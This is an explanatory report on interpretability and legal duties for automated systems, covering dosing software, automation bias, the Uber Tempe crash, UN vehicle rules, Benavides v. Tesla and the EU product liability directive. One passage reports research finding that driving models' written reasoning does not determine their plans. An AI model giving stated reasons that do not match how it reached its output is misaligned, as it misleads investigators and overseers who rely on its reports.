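# Interpretability and legal duties in automated navigation, identity checks and drug dosing

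## Automated decisions and what makes them interpretable

An automated decision is a decision or action that software produces with no human involvement, or too little to change the result. Software now makes such decisions when it steers vehicles, confirms or rejects people's identities, and sets drug doses. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the software got from its inputs to its output. Computer scientists work on it by building models that people can follow, or methods for explaining the ones they cannot. Interpretability is also a legal subject, because after an injury or a wrongful exclusion somebody will ask why the system did what it did.

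Automated driving software may detect a shape on the road ahead, assign it to a class (pedestrian, cyclist, plastic bag), predict where it will move, and decide whether to brake. At 72 km/h, the car travels 20 metres for every second this takes.

When a courier opens a work app, they take a selfie, which the app compares with the photo on file. This is a one-to-one check. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, computes how similar the two lists are, and lets the courier in if the score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a courier who scores 0.79 can't work that day. Police do a one-to-many search when they compare a face from a security camera with a whole database to find possible matches.

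Decision support software advises a professional. For example, a hospital program reads a patient's weight, age and other medicines and proposes a dose, which a doctor confirms or changes. A closed-loop system acts without anyone approving each step, as when an insulin pump repeatedly measures blood sugar and adjusts the flow.

### The terms, on one dosing rule

Writers on the subject often treat interpretability, explanation and attribution as synonyms, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) criticises. A small dosing rule, with a fictitious drug and numbers, shows how the three differ.

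Daily dose in mg = 2 + (0.1 × weight in kg) − (0.05 × age in years) − 3 if the patient takes an interacting medicine

A patient of 80 kg, aged 60, who takes the interacting medicine gets 2 + 8 − 3 − 3 = 4 mg.

The rule is an **interpretable model**, meaning its form is simple enough for a person to follow how the inputs produce the output. A nurse can redo the sum by hand. If someone has entered the weight in pounds instead of kilograms, 176 instead of 80, the rule yields 13.6 mg, and the nurse can trace the excess to the weight term. The category has no sharp boundary, but a sum with 130 terms would be too long for the nurse to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, offers no all-purpose definition. She describes such models as constrained in form, often by having few inputs, since people can hold only about seven things in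 mind at once.

Now suppose the hospital replaces the rule with a neural network, a model with millions of numerical weights, and the network also gives 4 mg. Nobody can follow the network's calculation, so a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards, called a **post-hoc explanation**. One such method runs the network on many patients and fits a simple formula to the answers. Even if that formula is identical to the rule above, the dose still comes from the network, not the formula.

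**Fidelity** is how closely the explanation matches what the network computed. If the formula and the network agree to within half a milligram for 90 patients in 100, a doctor who relies on the formula has a wrong explanation for the other ten and doesn't know which ten they are. Rudin considers that reason enough to distrust the explanations for all 100. The formula and the network can also agree on a dose but compute it differently. For example, a formula that used "takes blood-pressure tablets" instead of age might predict the network's doses almost as well, because older patients take such tablets more often, even if the network never received that information.

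*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy. If a network outputs a dose of 4 mg when the right dose was 6 mg, an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the network even though the dose is wrong. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes that readers can also misunderstand a faithful explanation.

**Feature importance** is a post-hoc explanation that ranks the inputs by how much they influenced the output, relative to a point of comparison. For example, a 70-kg reference patient who is 50 and takes no other medicine gets 6.5 mg under the rule. The 80-kg patient gets 2.5 mg less, which is the sum of +1 mg for weight, −0.5 mg for age and −3 mg for the interacting medicine, so the medicine ranks first. If the reference patient also took that medicine, its contribution would be zero, even though the model and the 80-kg patient would be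 the same.

Each input's share of the output can be calculated exactly when the model is a plain sum, but only estimated when it is a neural network. *Evaluating Explainability* proposes checking the estimate by removing or altering one input at a time, since changing the top-ranked input should move the output most. A ranking that passes this check may still not describe causes. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most of these attribution methods measure associations, and reading them causally requires assumptions that people rarely state and that rarely hold in the data.

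A **counterfactual explanation** names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, without the interacting medicine, the dose would have been 7 mg. There is usually more than one such change. A patient 10 kg heavier would have got 5 mg, and so would a patient 20 years younger, though patients cannot change their age. Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas write in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) that such explanations generally look for the smallest change within the person's control, such as the rise in salary that would move a borrower into the low-risk class. Their report was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), whose members are regulators, companies and universities.

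A **decision log** is a stored record of a system's inputs, internal states and outputs at the time it acted. For the dosing rule, one line is enough: 14:02:10, weight 176, age 60, interacting medicine yes, rule version 3, output 13.6 mg, doctor's approval 14:02:13. The line doesn't explain the dose by itself, but anyone who also has the rule can recompute the dose and discover that the weight was in pounds. The three seconds between output and approval are evidence about the doctor's review. With a neural network, an investigator can at least rerun the model if the hospital kept the exact version.

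### Who needs the explanation, and for what

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to give someone information about how a decision was made. What the information must contain depends on who receives it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system into roles and suggests that the system's owners may want to give each role a different level of access, for instance by withholding explanations that would reveal other people's data.

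The operator in the moment is the driver, the doctor, or the employee who reviews a failed selfie. This person must decide, often within seconds, whether to accept or override one output. A doctor may only need to know that the recommended dose is low because of an interacting medicine, and a driver may only need a signal that the software can no longer detect the lane markings. A full account of the model would not help with either decision. Operators also have their own legal stake. Physicians must act in their patients' interests, and *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) argues that explanations should help such professionals understand their liability and contest bad outputs.

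The person affected has more time but less power. The courier wants to know that the score was 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80, and which old photo the app used, so as to challenge the lockout or take a better picture. This requires what specialists call a local explanation, which covers one decision, rather than a global one, which describes how the system works in general. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Companies do not always have a reason to be forthcoming, and *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* notes that developers and deployers sometimes use a system's opacity to evade liability.

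A regulator deciding whether to approve a system must judge how it will behave across all its future decisions, rather than reconstruct an accident or answer a complainant. The regulator therefore needs a global account of how the developer trained and tested the system, where it fails, and in what conditions it may operate. CERRE compares this account to the leaflet in a medicine box, which lists dosages and side effects.

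A court or an accident investigator examines a single event, with months to study it and experts to call on. They need the decision log, the exact version of the software, and a record of what the operator could see. CERRE groups regulators, judges and auditors as one audience, which is reasonable for audits but obscures this focus on a single event. A court and an investigator can also need different information from the same log, since the court has to assign responsibility and the investigator has to prevent the next crash.

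Developers also need explanations to find faults in their own models, and most research on explanation methods has served them. CERRE largely leaves developers out of its legal analysis because the market already gives them enough reason to seek explanations.

### Understanding a system or testing it

The first reason to require interpretability is that it helps people catch errors. A person who can follow the rule may notice the mistaken weight of 176 kg before the patient swallows 13.6 mg. People can also contest a decision more easily when they know its grounds. Interpretability makes it easier to establish who is liable for the overdose, which could be the fault of the nurse who typed pounds, the company that built in no check for implausible weights, or the hospital that used the program on patients it did not suit. Once an investigator has found the cause of an accident, the maker can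 repair every other copy of the software. CERRE lists serious accidents among the situations where detailed explanations are most worthwhile.

The main alternative is to prove performance by testing. The developer runs the system on many cases and counts the errors, and the regulator approves it if the error rate is low enough, whether or not anyone can follow the computation.

Tested performance, interpretability and transparency can each occur without the others. Transparency is openness about how a system works. If a company keeps the simple dosing rule secret, the rule is still interpretable in form, but nobody outside the company can inspect it. Rudin counts such proprietary models as black boxes, along with models too complicated to comprehend. Readers may still not understand a neural network even when a company publishes every weight. Either model could perform well or badly in a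 trial.

Reading a rule and testing it on patients also each catch faults that the other can miss. Anyone who reads the dosing rule can work out that a patient of 40 kg, aged 95, on the interacting medicine would get −1.75 mg, which is an impossible dose. A trial on a thousand ordinary patients might never include such a person. Even if the trial found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. But only outcomes in patients can show whether 0.1 mg per kilogram is the right figure for this drug.

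Explanations also take up staff time and computing. CERRE adds, in a report supported by Uber and other organisations, that they can push developers towards simpler models that predict less well. Rudin disputes that simpler models generally predict less well.

### Automation bias and the human who approves

Automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, makes it hard to avoid the choice by having a human approve every output. It causes commission errors, in which the doctor follows bad advice and signs for 13.6 mg, and omission errors, in which the doctor fails to act because no alert came.

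Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients each, and every case included one dangerous prescription. Some cases came with correct alerts, some with no alerts, and some with faulty alerts that missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and gave them access to a drug reference.

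| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students did much worse with faulty alerts than with none. The same figures show why hospitals want alerts. If these rates held constant, the alerts would have to be faulty in nearly six cases out of ten before students with alerts missed more dangerous prescriptions than students without them. A tool can therefore cause automation bias and still do good on balance, but the bias weakens the assumption that people can be relied on to catch the tool's failures.

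Experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures do not apply directly to a clinic.

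A more recent trial gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found that an assistant raised the share of consultations in which doctors listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of diagnoses by doctors who saw its suggestion matched its error, compared with 38.8% of diagnoses by doctors who didn't see it. The difference was not statistically significant. People and software sometimes make the same mistake independently, so counting every match as a case of following bad advice overstates the bias. One of the three authors works for the assistant's maker.

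Some researchers doubt that automation bias is a distinct phenomenon. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, three of which suggest that professionals mainly accept advice that agrees with what they already thought. The review still reports that most of the literature finds over-reliance and that explanations often fail to reduce it. It finds no good evidence that making people accountable for the result helps, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors the bias appears to vary with.

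How the operator went wrong may matter to a court. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who never look at readily available contrary evidence, which resembles negligence, from people who know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns of the opposite failing, in which reviewers reject a system's suggestions on principle.

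Even an alert and impartial reviewer needs time, information and the authority to reject the system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when the reviewer accepts the output simply because a machine produced it, even if a person signs the decision.

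The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes that organisations record every human override, cap each reviewer's workload, audit samples of the decision logs, and plant false outputs to measure how many the reviewers catch. It also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm.

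## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and was testing it on public roads, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal blame.

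### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system tracked her until the crash but kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
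| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
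| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | | Driver takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The label supplied a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

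Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object. It then had only one position for her, and it needed at least two to detect that she was crossing the road. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for some history to build up, but the goal assigned to that label led the software to predict that she would move along the next lane, when she was walking across it.

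In one passage, the NTSB says the software never labeled Herzberg a "pedestrian" because she was not at a crosswalk. Its technical description supports a narrower claim, that the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. The software could still predict from their speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. This design explains why the label would have helped less on this stretch of road, but not why the software never applied it to Herzberg.

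The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency it held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the driver could take over, but the software did not alert her. Uber added the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. This worry was reasonable, since another vehicle had rear-ended a test car in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

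After the second had passed, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin slowing the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone could not have stopped the car in time. The brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum at the permitted rate of build-up, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The four seconds of wrong predictions before that had wasted more time than the delay did.

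The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a track test by Thatcham Research in the UK supported the same conclusion.

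### Why investigators could reconstruct it

Uber's system was modular, with separate stages for detecting and labelling objects, predicting their paths, and planning the car's movements. The stages exchanged results in a form that engineers could read, such as "bicycle, stationary, not in the car's path", and the system stored them. Investigators could use this log to trace the error to the step where relabelling an object erased its earlier positions.

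The log recorded the labels but not what in the laser data had produced them. It also came from Uber, which supplied a summary and a playback of the sensor data, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Investigators found the car's recorded movements consistent with data from Volvo's own control modules, but they could not use that data to confirm the labels.

Uber then tested the diagnosis by running the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when the label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. The company told the NTSB that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result supports the diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much each fix contributed, because the new version contained other changes too.

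Road testing had not removed the fault. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software still had the rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed. Someone reading that rule could have asked what would happen to a person whose label kept changing, just as someone reading the dosing rule can find the patient who gets a negative dose.

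### One network from camera to steering

An end-to-end driving system replaces the separate stages with one neural network, which turns camera images into steering and speed commands. If a car with such a system had hit Herzberg, its log could hold the images, the commands and many intermediate numbers. An investigator would learn when the car began to brake, but might find no entry like "bicycle, stationary", because the network does not have to sort objects into human categories.

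The investigator could still experiment on the exact version of the network, for instance by erasing the bicycle from the images and checking whether the car then brakes. This would produce a counterfactual explanation, but the network may react to traces of the editing as well as to the missing bicycle.

In Tempe, the labels passed between the software's readable stages let investigators follow the log, but they also caused the software to lose track of Herzberg's movement. An end-to-end network has no such handover, so it cannot fail in exactly this way, though it may fail to account for a pedestrian's movement for other reasons. A law requiring readable stages could therefore make cars easier to investigate but worse at driving.

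Some developers try to get both by having the network write out its reasons. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) studied driving models that write their reasoning before they plan a path. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's own motion and route sharply reduced it. The paper concludes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not determine the plan.

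NVIDIA addresses this gap in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) by rewarding a model during training when its stated reason matches its planned path, and reports that the two then match more often. Even when they match, the model may have computed the path from something else. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested 12 vision-language models and found that they often gave plausible answers about road scenes even when the images were degraded or missing. A crash investigator could use a model's stated reason as a lead to check by rerunning the model, but could not rely on it as the NTSB relied on Uber's labels.

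### Who answered for the death

Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, took over the case and in March 2019 found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She recommended further work on what the person in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, would or should have seen. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber within two weeks of the crash, and no trial examined the software.

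The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

Much of the NTSB report fits the argument. The tablet in front of Vasquez showed the route and the car's movement, so she could not know that the labels were changing or that the software was holding back the brakes. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at operators. The NTSB adds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse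 at it as the automation improves. It calls this automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias.

However, Uber employed Vasquez to watch the road. She did not need to understand the software to do that, since a driver who sees a person ahead has reason to brake however the software classifies that person. Video showed her looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The phone was streaming a video throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to it and was checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

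The reply is convincing about Vasquez's conduct, but it does not explain why she alone faced a charge. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, which were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Prosecutors can more easily prove that one person looked at a phone than that design decisions made across a company amount to a crime.

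An earlier warning might have helped Vasquez in the car, though a better explanation of the software would have done little. In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning that Uber had disabled would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

### What automated vehicles must record and demonstrate

In 2018, Arizona imposed few rules on Uber's testing and required no application for tests with a person in the car. Nationally, safety self-assessments were voluntary. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) make them compulsory for companies testing automated driving systems, and NHTSA (2020) replied by letter.

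The first global rules for fully automated vehicles are close to taking effect. A United Nations forum approved them in June 2026 in two identical sets, CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. One set belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which lets manufacturers sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks. The other belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition.

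After the June vote, the 1958 version still had to go to the parties. The United Nations (2026) notified them of it on 30 July as draft Regulation 185, which counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the wait at roughly one month. The EU already has its own approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes, and for automated valet parking.

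The UN rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. They rely more on continuing duties than on pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers must maintain an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles' performance on the road, and submit a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market.

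A safety case for Uber's 2018 software would have had to cover people who cross the road outside crosswalks. It would still have been the company's own argument, and its reliability would have depended on the auditors who challenged it. A prototype like the Tempe car would probably fall outside the regulation, because it concerns approval for the market.

The rules also do not appear to favour readable stages over a single network. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the rules' approach technology neutral.

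Every vehicle must carry a recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it should store time-stamped events, such as when someone switches the system on or off, and more detailed motion and sensor data around a collision. In April 2026 the drafters agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In Tempe that window would have covered the 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact.

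Images would have shown Herzberg crossing, but investigators needed the labels and predicted paths to explain why the car did not brake. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists provisions on recording "detected objects" that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed in February 2026. Detected objects are the type of entry closest to Uber's labels. An end-to-end network may not keep a list of objects to record. Its developer could add an output that lists them, but investigators would then have to test whether the steering depended on that list.

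The recorder should let investigators depend less on the manufacturer than the NTSB did on Uber. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The parties in Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, also disputed access to crash data. In the United States, SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) sets out a common format for such records, but it is a recommended practice, not a law.

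The record can also protect the person in the driver's seat. In Great Britain, if the data show that the system was driving, the company responsible for the system is liable instead of that person, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* by TRL, a British transport research organisation. A test driver whose job is to supervise the system may not get this protection. In Tempe, prosecutors charged Vasquez even though the log clearly showed that the software was driving.

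## Proving a defect: Benavides v. Tesla and the EU product liability rules

To win compensation from a product's maker, an injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This is hard to prove when the product is software, because the maker holds most of the evidence and may not understand how the model works. Herzberg's family settled with Uber, so no court decided whether that car's software was defective, but a federal jury in Miami decided a similar question in Benavides v. Tesla.

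### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver supervises. CBT News reports that McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and struck an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

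Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued both McGee, who settled, and Tesla. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary, lists three alleged design defects:

- Autopilot shut off if a driver kept his hands off the wheel too long, but he could restart it at once by shifting into park and back into drive.
- Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could use it on any road with lane markings.
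- The car neither warned McGee nor braked when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Their lead lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the jury cleared Tesla after hearing that the driver had been drinking. But Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had no part in how McGee used the car.

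Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to a jury in June 2025. She dismissed the claim that this particular car had a manufacturing fault and a claim of negligent misrepresentation (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She reasoned that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. His testimony describes an omission error of the kind that automation bias causes.

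On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed 33%.

| Part of the award | Amount Tesla owes |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | About $243 million |

The jury imposed punitive damages on Tesla alone. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* describes the verdict as the first to find Autopilot defective. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

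### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. It argued that the car was not defective, that it had given drivers extensive warnings, and that Florida law barred punitive damages or at least capped them at three times the compensation Tesla owed. Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She found that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

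Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several supporters filed briefs on 9 July 2026. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to apply the cap. The cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

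Business groups object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending. This objection has the widest consequences, because if the court agrees, it could overturn both the finding that Autopilot was defective and the damages.

### What the car recorded

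The plaintiffs had trouble getting the data they needed from the car. They said at trial that the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the package. The plaintiffs then hired a specialist who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla acknowledged that its servers held a copy but denied withholding the data on purpose.

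The plaintiffs' experts used the data to show that Autopilot was steering, that the car had detected obstacles ahead, and that it had not alerted McGee to take over. The map data also marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. Tesla could use the same records to show that McGee was pressing the accelerator. In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that the judge should have excluded "data-related evidence" as prejudicial.

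The plaintiffs needed these records but not an interpretable model. Anyone with a similar car could test whether Autopilot restarts after a shift into park, or whether it runs on a road with cross traffic. The log showed that McGee had been using it on such a road. To assess the missing warning, the jury had to know what the car detected and what it did next. If the car detected a pedestrian and carried on, the jury could find it unsafe without knowing which calculation caused the failure.

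If the car had not detected anyone, the log would have been less useful. The plaintiffs might have had to show that a reasonably safe system would have detected her, for instance by testing other cars in the same conditions. An interpretable model could have helped explain the failure, as Uber's readable stages did in Tempe, though even a fully interpretable model is of little use without a record of its inputs.

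### How the EU directive shifts the burden

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make this kind of proof easier. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and keeps their central principle that the injured person does not have to prove the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people have a right to expect or that the law requires.

The directive applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, so neither the old rules nor the new ones covered products first supplied on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a software update that substantially changes a product may bring it under the new ones.

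Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant first has to show that a product is involved. Software counts, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and so does a digital service that a product needs in order to work. The directive's explanatory recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. Free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity does not count.

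Once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. A judge could therefore order a company to turn a raw log into a readable timeline. The recitals refer to compiling and classifying available evidence, so the duty probably does not extend to creating a post-hoc explanation of a neural network.

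Article 10 lists three situations in which the court presumes that the product was defective:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence. A carmaker that wrongly denied having crash data would risk this presumption.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes a product that lacks a log the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

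Florida also has a defect presumption. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that an appeals court there upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

In technically or scientifically complex cases, Article 10 offers a last presumption to a claimant who still cannot prove the case. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if, despite the company's disclosure, proof is excessively difficult for the claimant and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such difficulty. They add that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, or even how its characteristics make the causal link hard to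 prove.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence. The maker of a neural network might invoke it by arguing that nobody can interpret the network. That argument looks weak wherever ordinary testing would have exposed the fault, because testing can reveal a fault without revealing its cause.

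### Three invented claims

Suppose that in 2027 a new car steers itself along a motorway using live road data from its maker. A faulty update marks a closed lane as open, and the car hits a barrier, breaking a passenger's leg. She describes the crash, and the court orders the maker to disclose the car's log and the road data, which show the lane as open. The road data counts as a component of the car, so she can prove the defect without anyone examining the steering software. A broken leg is a typical result of hitting a barrier, so the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. The maker cannot argue in its defence that the car was safe when sold, because the maker controlled the update.

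Even if the driver was looking at his phone, the maker would owe the passenger the same compensation, because Article 13 of the European Union directive does not allow a third party's conduct to reduce the maker's liability. Under such a rule, Tesla would have been liable for all $129 million of the compensation in Benavides rather than a third of it, although it could have tried to recover part from McGee. According to the recitals, makers should also foresee lapses in concentration, and warnings do not cure an otherwise defective product. If the driver himself sued, the court could reduce his compensation for his own fault.

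In the second claim, a hospital program that runs on a neural network recommends 13.6 mg of a drug for a patient who should get 4 mg. A doctor approves the dose, and the patient suffers internal bleeding. The patient also has a liver disease that could have caused the bleeding.

The court orders the program's maker to disclose the log. If the log shows a weight of 176, someone typed pounds instead of kilograms, and the program did what its designers intended. The patient can still argue that people have a right to expect a dosing program to flag a sudden jump from 80 to 176, because typing errors are foreseeable.

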